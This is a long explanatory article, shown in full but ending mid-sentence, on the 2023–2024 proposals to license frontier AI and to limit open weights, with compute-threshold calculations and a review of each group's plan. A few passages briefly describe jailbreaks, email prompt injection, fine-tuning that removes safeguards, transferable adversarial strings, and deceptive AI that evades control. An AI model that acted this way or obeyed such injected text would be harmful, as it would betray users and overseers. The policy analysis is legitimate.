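# Proposals to license frontier AI training and limit open weights, 2023–2024, and the opposition they met

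## What is frontier licensing, and why did safety advocates want it?

Frontier AI licensing requires developers to get a government's permission before they train, hold or release an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Several AI safety groups, which campaign for rules against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, asked lawmakers for licensing in 2023 and 2024, though they did not all want the same rules. They often also asked for limits on publishing such models for anyone to download. Open-source developers and many academics fought the proposals. Some of them later fought milder bills too, and whether the early proposals caused this depends a good deal on what each one would have required.

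### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

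A trained model can be stored in a single file and run for far less than it cost to train. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the largest model described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), has 70 billion weights in a file of about 129 gigabytes. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train it. Anyone can run a copy on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

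A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use it through a website or an API, an interface that passes each request through the developer's own computers. Or it can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but the traditional definition of that term has further requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected to Meta's use of the term for Llama 2, whose licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train other language models. The term is still used loosely. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the Initiative's definition requires.

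Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. It costs far less than training from scratch. A law firm might use it to make a general model better at contracts, and someone else might use it to make the same model stop refusing dangerous requests. When customers fine-tune a model through an API, the developer can inspect their examples and refuse the job. Once the weights are public, people can fine-tune the model without this check.

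### Training compute

Most of the proposals picked out models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, measures this in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because FLOP is a total rather than a rate per second, training the same model takes the same compute on a slow cluster as on a fast one.

A simple formula gives a good estimate:

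C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 6 covers two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, bringing the total to six.

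Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024). For the 70-billion-parameter version:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta's own records are consistent with the estimate. The company reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that they ran at a little over 40% of their peak, which is normal for a large training run.

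The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25 times the compute used for Llama 2 70B. A rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP would cover only models trained with at least about 120 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

### Four strengths of rule

"Regulating frontier AI" can mean very different things, and much of the later quarrel turned on which of them a proposal contained.

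| Rule | What the developer must do | Does the model need prior approval? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Tell the government about a training run or a test result | No | US executive order of October 2023 |
| Required testing | Evaluate the model and deal with the risks found | No | EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP |
| Licence | Get permission before training, holding or releasing the model | Yes | Approval of new medicines |
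| Prohibition | Refrain from building or releasing the model | No approval is on offer | A fixed cap on training compute |

Licensing goes much further than testing because a developer cannot proceed until the regulator approves. Under a reporting or testing rule, a developer that does the paperwork can go ahead even if officials dislike the result. A licence can also become a ban in practice if some kinds of developer cannot meet its conditions. That possibility mattered a great deal to people who publish model weights.

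Any of the four rules needs a test of which models it covers. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but developers know before a training run begins whether it will cross a compute threshold, because they have to plan and pay for the compute. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest early case for licensing, valued this property highly because they wanted a rule that could apply during development. They also liked that compute is expensive. They estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, so a threshold set there would not cover universities and small companies.

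Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, falls smoothly as compute grows. When the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, the predicted loss is proportional to C^(−0.054), where C is compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12%. Small reductions like this have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

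The relationship between training compute and capability is loose, though, and it shifts over time. Better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same compute. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total. It scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 126 for the original GPT-4, a difference nearly three times the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed threshold. More models also exceed it as training budgets grow. Epoch tentatively estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

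Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accepted this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" that is nonetheless easy to measure, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, though they had no definite recommendation, and suggested that the threshold might fall over time according to a formula. They also noted that someone could download an open-weight model trained with just less compute than the threshold and train it further until it crossed. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

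A compute threshold used as a filter can be crude, because a harmless model that crosses it only has to go through some tests. The crudeness is a bigger problem when a developer who crosses the threshold needs permission to continue.

### The argument for licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with 24 contributors, including academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would themselves have needed the licences. Not every contributor endorsed every claim. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper focuses on those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. The contributors did not think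 any model then in use had reached that point.

Anderljung and colleagues begin by arguing that new capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. Average error falls smoothly with compute, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Over fairly narrow ranges of scale, language models went from failing to succeeding at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers had called these jumps a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer until it gets there. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted the jump. This reply seems right, at least for regulators, who would still be surprised by a jump that only a cleverly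 chosen measure could have predicted.

People continue to discover unexpected abilities in models after release. Users found that models solve problems better when told to think step by step, and models gain further abilities when people connect them to search engines and other tools. A developer can therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it.

Even if the developer does know, it has no reliable way to make the model safe in use. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant then reads and follows. Even a perfectly obedient model would leave a problem, because the harm often depends on context that the developer never sees. For example, people can use the same writing ability to produce a company newsletter or propaganda.

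The last step of the argument is that a model can spread easily once it has been trained. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on public websites. A month later a team at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. Thieves could also take a model before its developer released it.

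If all this is correct, the usual way of regulating technology is inadequate for frontier AI. Governments usually regulate how a product is used in places such as hospitals, banks or power stations, and punish firms when something goes wrong. But criminals and hostile states would not follow those rules, and fining a firm does not recover a model that has been copied. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should also cover development. They called for safety standards, disclosure and reporting so that governments can see what developers are training, and a way to make developers comply.

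"Frontier AI Regulation" discusses licensing only as a way to secure compliance, and with heavy caveats. It first considers voluntary certification, which it finds insufficient on its own, and then an authority with the power to fine developers that break the rules. Licensing is the most stringent option, "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. The paper warns that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It therefore does not call for licensing the AI of its day, although people have sometimes read it that way.

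The same paper said it would be prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could have dangerous capabilities, which would put the condition for licensing perhaps a year or two away. It also argued that a licence to deploy might not be enough, because weights can leak before deployment and companies use their models internally long before releasing them to the public. A licence to develop could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper cited precedents in American law, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens.

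Two of the proposed safety standards would have particularly affected open release. The first was that a developer should be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice. As one way to preserve that ability, the paper suggests not open-sourcing a model until it appears safe enough. The second standard covered models whose test results are inconclusive. For these, the paper suggests limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties, and close monitoring for a period such as twelve months. Because publishing weights makes them available to everyone, this standard could rule out open release for a year even if no one had found a danger in the model.

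Anderljung and colleagues still called open-sourcing "an important public good", and they acknowledged that licensing carried risks. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and governments could abuse their control over the technology. Firms with the expertise that regulators need could also bend the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. The paper's remedies for capture, such as cooling-off periods before regulators take industry jobs, are standard and rather general. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who gave feedback on the paper, put far more weight on these dangers in a long reply published that same month.

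### The argument against releasing the most capable weights

Seger and colleagues addressed open release directly in a September 2023 paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Three of the paper's authors had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Safety advocates' main point is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that discovers a serious flaw in a model behind an API can fix the model or switch it off for everyone. A company that has published the weights cannot change or switch off the copies on other people's machines. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. People have a reason to update ordinary software because the patch protects them. A safety patch for an AI model usually removes an ability, so the people who most want that ability have the most reason to keep the old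 version.

Users can easily remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter against unsafe pictures that users could disable by deleting one line of code. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more work to remove, because someone has to fine-tune the model, but Seger and colleagues judged that one graduate course in machine learning would teach a person enough to do it. They noted that teaching a model new dangerous skills is harder, since it takes suitable data and more expertise. Open weights can also help attackers get around the safeguards of closed models. Researchers used two open models to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

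Open-source programmers reasonably reply to such arguments that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and the fixes are quick and complete. Seger and colleagues accepted this for software but doubted that it applies to large AI models. Nobody understands a large model's internals well enough to locate a fault the way a programmer finds a bug, fixes tend to be partial, and there is no dependable way to deliver them to everyone who has a copy. They called their conclusion tentative and said the balance would vary by model and use.

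They wrote that the benefits of open-sourcing seemed clearly to have outweighed the risks up to then. They did not say that any existing model was too risky to release, and they made no prediction about the next generation. They recommended that developers assess each highly capable model before release and withhold the weights if the threats are significant and the benefits do not outweigh them. They were less specific about government action, listing licensing with liability law and fines as possible ways to enforce safety measures.

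The benefits they conceded are substantial:

- Outsiders can examine an open model for bias, bugs and hidden dangers without asking its maker, and some dangers only show up when a tester fine-tunes the weights.
- Safety research gains too. Work on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, needs full or nearly full access to the model's internals.
- People can adapt a model to needs that its developer never considered, such as languages with few speakers.
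- Free models put pressure on the prices and profits of the large companies, and give smaller groups a say in how the technology develops.

Seger and colleagues thought that several benefits of open release would shrink at the frontier, where few outsiders can afford the computers to run the largest models, let alone train rivals. They added that open release can strengthen the company that releases the model, by giving it free improvements to its product and a pool of programmers who already know its tools. Instead of full release, they proposed releasing a model in stages, letting vetted researchers download it, and building special APIs for research.

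The company still decides who gets access under these substitutes, a weakness the paper itself describes. It may favour friendly researchers, and it shapes what they can discover by choosing what to show them. In one case the paper cites, researchers could not properly compare two of OpenAI's models because they could not find out whether both had the same base model. For someone who values openness as a check on powerful companies, access by permission gives up the main benefit.

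Seger and colleagues wanted developers to test how dangerous a bad actor could make a model by fine-tuning it, as well as how it behaves as shipped. OpenAI showed that this was workable in August 2025, when it ran such a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed model the company already offered. Such tests help assess marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do, which became the centre of the academic debate.

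### How far open models now trail

The gap between open and closed models has stayed short, though its size depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed model, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months in May 2026. Harder or more specialised tests often show a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the top open model six to seven months behind in hacking skills, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to five months on a set of narrow hacking tasks, down from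 six to ten in 2025. All of these estimates compare publicly available models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Seger and colleagues are right about safeguards, society has between three and eight months from when a dangerous ability first appears in a public closed model until anyone can download it with the protections removed. An American restriction on weights would now do little by itself to lengthen that time, because the leading open model comes from China.

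## What did safety groups propose in 2023, and which existing models would it have caught?

In the summer of 2023, the best open-weight model was Llama 2, which came from an American company and was well behind GPT-4. A new American law could therefore have greatly affected which weights the public got. Several safety groups recommended exact thresholds, many of them low enough to cover Llama 2 or models released within a few months of it.

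The effect of a low threshold on open models depends on which rules apply above it. A few groups wanted to prohibit all models above their threshold, open or closed. Others asked for licences or safety measures, often without mentioning open release, but a developer cannot carry out some of those measures once it has released a model's weights.

### The Center for AI Safety

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. It got more than 1,400 responses. One came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit best known for a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety reported that its submission supported licensing. The blogger 1a3orn quoted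 the submission's numbers in January 2024, in an essay attacking proposals of this kind. A system would count as "powerful" if it reached any one of three levels, all of which the Center offered as examples:

- 10^23 FLOP of training compute, roughly what OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in 2020
- 80 billion parameters
- more than 70% on MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had led the team that made it. The test mostly measures knowledge, so a model can do well on it without being able to do anything dangerous.

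Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes. The largest used more than eight times the Center's compute figure, and the 13-billion-parameter version, which people can run on a good home computer, also crosses the line:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Only the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, falls below the threshold. The Center wrote its comment shortly before Llama 2 came out, but some models already in circulation were over the threshold too. The largest version of the first LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM, which a large academic collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it crosses two of the three thresholds, though it was fairly weak by 2023 standards.

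In the newsletter's examples, a company might have to secure its systems against thieves, plan for incidents and commit to gradual deployment before training a frontier model. Afterwards it might have to demonstrate that the model is safe, as drug makers do for new medicines. These duties conflict with open release, although none explicitly forbids it. A developer can hardly promise to protect its weights from theft and then post them online, and deployment stops being gradual once anyone can have a copy. 1a3orn called the result an effective ban on open-sourcing, which seems right unless the regulator waived those conditions for open models.

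The same newsletter said that open-source developers would probably be unaffected, because the proposals then under discussion required licences only for a handful of systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. This seems inconsistent with the Center's own threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 210 times that much compute.

### The Future Society

The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, aimed its proposal at the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) divides providers into three tiers. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the fewest duties, about 14 providers of "Type-I" general-purpose models would have more, and about 10 providers of cutting-edge "Type-II" models would have the full set. The tiers are meant to reflect the generality of a model's capabilities, with training compute as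 a stand-in until someone finds a better measure.

According to 1a3orn, Type II began at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B meets both thresholds, though its MMLU score of 68.9% only just qualifies. The duties 1a3orn listed include continuously monitoring the model's behaviour and being able to roll it back or shut it down after deployment, which no one can do for weights on other people's machines.

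The Future Society's proposed rules would therefore have been incompatible with open release of a Type-II model, even though the duties themselves do not amount to a licence. The group probably intended this. The blueprint includes measures for open-source governance, and 1a3orn quoted a passage in which the group called Meta's release of LLaMA a "particularly egregious case of misuse".

### The Center for AI Policy

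The Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation despite the similar name, launched in Washington in August 2023. Many AI governance groups were doing research and building credibility for later, but this one wanted to get laws passed straight away. In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2023) proposed a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license frontier models. Developers would also face strict liability for severe harms, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. In another launch post, the Center described the aim as a "stop button" that would let the authority shut down frontier development in a clear emergency.

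The first draft treated a model as frontier AI if it crossed any one of four thresholds: a set training cost, a set parameter count, 1 trillion training tokens, or 70% on MMLU. The group's executive director, Thomas Larsen, gave the parameter threshold as 70 billion in the discussion under the announcement.

The token threshold would have caught far more models than the others. Small models cost less to run, so developers often train them on much more text than would give the best result for the training budget. Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was over the token threshold even though its training compute was below the Center for AI Safety's threshold. Every Llama model then available was over the token threshold except the two smallest of the first generation. Commenters also listed MPT, Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and others.

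Larsen explained the 70% line by pointing to Llama 2, the best open model, which scored 68.9%. Anyone could already download a model that strong, so regulating anything weaker would achieve little, while people might plausibly build stronger models into something dangerous. This reasoning is coherent, but the line was only 1.1 points above Llama 2's score, a gap that fine-tuning can close. One commenter said that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had already passed 70%.

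In an October statement to the National AI Advisory Committee, Larsen (2023) proposed that companies should have to apply to the regulator for a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model. The regulator would decide based on whether the company's planned safety and security measures matched the expected risks. The statement gives no threshold and does not mention open release, so a developer could in principle have got a licence to publish weights.

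1a3orn, citing an interview with the group, reported that it now wanted to ban the open-sourcing of any model in a "high risk" category, starting at 3 × 10^24 FLOP or 85% on MMLU. This threshold was much higher than the group's previous one, and Llama 2 70B was well below it. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU in OpenAI's own tests, so the rule would have banned open release even of models that scored slightly below GPT-4.

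The Center for AI Policy kept loosening its definitions. Its 2024 model bill, as quoted in Zvi's *RTFB*, initially put models under 10^24 FLOP in a "low-concern" tier. Its 2025 redraft exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, about 300 times the upper estimate of what Meta spent on computing for Llama 2 70B.

### PauseAI, StopAI and the compute caps

PauseAI is a protest movement that wants to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. It asks for a treaty and an international agency with two separate powers over training. One is to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters, according to the October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024). 1a3orn had quoted the same figure in January 2024. That threshold is low enough that it would have covered GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019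 and that struggles to stay on topic for a page.

PauseAI would also forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, takes over 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 itself took more than twice that much compute, which would put it over the limit. The agency would have to approve open releases, like any other deployment, and could do so only after finding no dangerous capabilities. A small open model could pass. PauseAI also wants to make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models, which would strongly discourage publishing weights.

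Some campaigners wanted a cap on training compute, with no licences for models above it. 1a3orn described a campaign called StopAI, advised by the London AI company Conjecture, that wanted to end all AI trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The cap would have ruled out both open and closed models, including GPT-3.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), the most detailed case for a compute cap, came out just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Miotti and Wasil wrote it for the campaign group Control AI, and Miotti also worked at Conjecture. They proposed banning the development of any system above 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", except inside a single international laboratory. In a band below the cap, developers would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence of safety. Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts did not know how to produce such evidence,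 so this requirement might also have acted as a ban.

They left the bottom of the band open, but *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty that Miotti helped to write, starts regulation at 10^21 FLOP. Even Llama 2 7B used 84 times that much training compute. Each country would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The ban on possession would apply to people who had already downloaded an open model's weights.

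The treaty also counts only 32-bit floating-point operations, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16 or even 8 bits because it is faster. Read literally, the treaty would miss most of the compute it was meant to limit, presumably because of a drafting slip.

The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, proposed an even lower limit in a student competition. It invited law and philosophy students to draft a treaty that would, among other things, prohibit training any model with more than 500 million parameters. GPT-2 is three times that size. However, a competition brief isn't equivalent to a legislative proposal.

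### Which models cross which lines

The table below applies the proposed compute thresholds to five open-weight models. The Center for AI Safety's comment, The Future Society's top tier and the StopAI campaign all use 10^23. Miotti and Wasil's cap is 10^24, the Center for AI Policy's later figure is 3 × 10^24, and PauseAI's upper limit is 10^25. Training compute is estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table gives parameters in billions (bn) and tokens in trillions (tn).

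| Model and release date | 6 × N × D | Training FLOP | Over 10^23? | Over 10^24? | Over 3 × 10^24? | Over 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 6 × 70bn × 2tn | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 6 × 180bn × 3.5tn | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 6 × 405bn × 15.6tn | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
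| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 × 37bn × 14.8tn | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 6 × 32bn × 30tn | 5.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the five reaches 10^26 FLOP, the line in the US executive order of October 2023.

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Their training compute therefore depends on the parameters active for each token, not the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which is how it took less compute than Falcon 180B while being far larger and far more capable. Rules based on parameter counts must specify whether they mean total or active parameters, since an 80-billion threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3 only if it counted the total. A commenter raised this problem with the Center for AI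 Policy's draft, and Larsen said he would think about excluding mixture-of-experts models but was worried about creating loopholes.

DeepSeek-V3 is only about 10% over the 3 × 10^24 FLOP threshold. Training it on 13.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion would have put it just under, with very little loss in quality, and a developer that knew about the threshold could easily have done this. The MMLU trigger would still have caught DeepSeek-V3, which scores about 87%, as does Llama 3.1 405B. PauseAI's rule on expected capabilities would cover Kimi K2.5, which was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but is well ahead of the original GPT-4.

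Three of the five models come from outside the United States: Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, and DeepSeek and Kimi from China. A US licensing requirement could have hindered American companies that hosted or fine-tuned these models, but it could not have stopped the models' release. 1a3orn made this point about Falcon at the time.

### Did safety groups try to criminalise existing models?

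According to 1a3orn's essay, many safety organisations had advocated bans that would have made it a crime to open-source models that existed in January 2024, and even more had pushed for rules that would hold open models at about their current level. 1a3orn wrote the essay to rebut people who reassured users of open models that almost nobody wanted to ban the models they were using.

1a3orn was right about the numbers. The Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, the Center for AI Policy's first draft, PauseAI and StopAI all proposed thresholds that at least one version of Llama 2 exceeds. The claim that safety groups had only ever targeted a few future models was therefore wrong.

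The word "criminalise" is harder to defend. 1a3orn quoted thresholds and duties, but no criminal penalties. The Center for AI Safety wanted licences, as did the Center for AI Policy at first, and The Future Society wanted safety duties. Each proposal could have kept Llama 2 from being released openly, but by setting conditions that Meta could not meet. The difference may be slight for someone who wants to download the model. It matters more for judging what the groups intended and how easily they could have fixed the problem, since an exemption from two or three conditions would have been enough.

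Some of the essay's evidence is also weaker, because it consists of remarks by individuals in the field about what they wanted rather than proposals for a law. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, called for government action to prevent the release of "a LLaMA 2". The head of another group, SaferAI, said he was fine with open source up to about the level of the first LLaMA.

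Larsen had answered much of this criticism in August 2023, when 1a3orn and others objected to the Center for AI Policy's draft. He said the group would exempt existing open models, because getting them back was "intractable" and was not the goal. He removed the token trigger. He also planned a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless, and a tiered system that would require only reporting for models in the lower tiers.

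Under the exemption, nobody would have had to delete Llama 2. But 1a3orn's main argument was that if these rules had been in force earlier, Meta could not have released Llama 2, and the thousands of models and safety studies based on it would not exist. An exemption for models already released when a law passes does not address that argument. It also wasn't clear how the rules would treat new fine-tuned versions of an exempt model. One commenter's search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results.

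Dropping the token trigger mattered because Llama 2 70B was at or just under the parameter and MMLU thresholds, and the smaller Llama 2 models were below both. Falcon 180B, released about a week after the announcement, exceeded both.

Larsen's main argument was that the definition described which models the authority had legal power over, not which ones it would restrict. He thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. But he argued that the definition had to be broad because nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training, and a narrow definition might miss a dangerous one.

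This reply is much weaker under a licensing law, because every covered developer has to wait for permission by default. It would be strong if the law instead gave the government power to inspect, or to intervene when something looks wrong. In the same discussion, Larsen described the 70% line as the level at which the government could say no. A fast track would reduce the problem to some paperwork and a delay, but in August 2023 it was only a plan. How much it would help depends on how fast it is and whether a hobbyist can use it.

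Larsen also wrote that open-sourcing models at the current frontier was dangerous and that he wanted to "prevent future extensions of the bar". This supports 1a3orn's second claim, about keeping open models at their existing level, better than the first. The limit would soon have restricted new open models. 1a3orn thought an open model as good as GPT-4 was reasonably likely to appear in 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B reached that level in July of that year.

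Miotti's draft treaty, which 1a3orn did not discuss, best fits the word "criminalise". It would have required countries to prohibit the possession and use of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, with no exemption for existing systems. Falcon 180B had been available for nearly two months when Miotti and Wasil's paper cited the treaty, and anyone with a copy would have possessed a prohibited system, although the treaty leaves the penalties to each country. The treaty would also have prohibited GPT-4, so it did not single out open models.

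### Groups that did not ask for such limits

Many safety groups never proposed a threshold that would have caught an existing open model. The Future of Life Institute organised the best-known demand of the period, the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause covered training runs for models larger than GPT-4 and that systems already on the market could stay there. No open model was close to GPT-4 at the time.

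The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for audits before large training runs and licences for the most powerful systems, with developers having to prove that a system was fit to deploy. In October, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, repeated the request in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to members of Congress. The letter gives no compute figure and does not mention open weights, so an open-source developer could reasonably have worried about where Congress would set the threshold, but could not have named a model that the letter would have banned.

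The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published Seger and colleagues' paper on open release, answered the same NTIA consultation as the Center for AI Safety. It focused on audits and assessments of foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues did discuss licensing, but their example threshold of 10^26 FLOP was a thousand times higher than the Center for AI Safety's.

Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, wrote that current systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe (MIRI, 2024). MIRI was responding to a US government request for comment on open weights, and it wanted to set a precedent that developers of later systems would release weights only when they could be confident that no catastrophe would follow.

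Direct calls to ban open release are fairly rare. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made one in its recommendations to South Korea, saying that governments should prohibit the open-sourcing of high-risk systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes most safety organisations as "quietly neutral" on the subject, with a few whose policies would rule out open weights as a side effect. That description fits the Center for AI Safety's comment, but it fits the Center for AI Policy less well, since Larsen told his critics that he wanted to stop open models from getting stronger.

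## How would the 2024 model legislation have worked?

Most of the 2023 proposals named thresholds and duties but did not specify who would read an application, how long a decision would take, or what a rejected developer could do next. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy supplied these details in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It was model legislation, a complete bill drafted by an outside group in the hope that lawmakers would adopt it, and had no sponsor in Congress when it was released. Jason Green-Lowe, who had succeeded Larsen as the group's executive director, argued in the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risks of advanced AI. He wanted a federal law to monitor frontier systems and let the government step in quickly in an emergency.

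In *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text and offered to help adapt it, so the bill was partly an opening offer. It was also the clearest statement yet of what a licensing law might contain, and opponents reasonably treated it that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the bill's aims, went through it clause by clause.

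### The agency and the four tiers

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), led by an administrator nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. To guard against regulatory capture, it barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after they left. It also barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from senior posts. Zvi worried that these rules were too harsh. They would have excluded many of the people who know most about training large models, though FAISA could have hired faster than other agencies and paid 150% of the usual salary in many posts.

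FAISA would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Which systems it covers | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the model monthly |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities "at or very near the frontier" | Get permits |
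| Extremely high concern | FAISA to define within 12 months | FAISA to set deployment requirements within 30 months |

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

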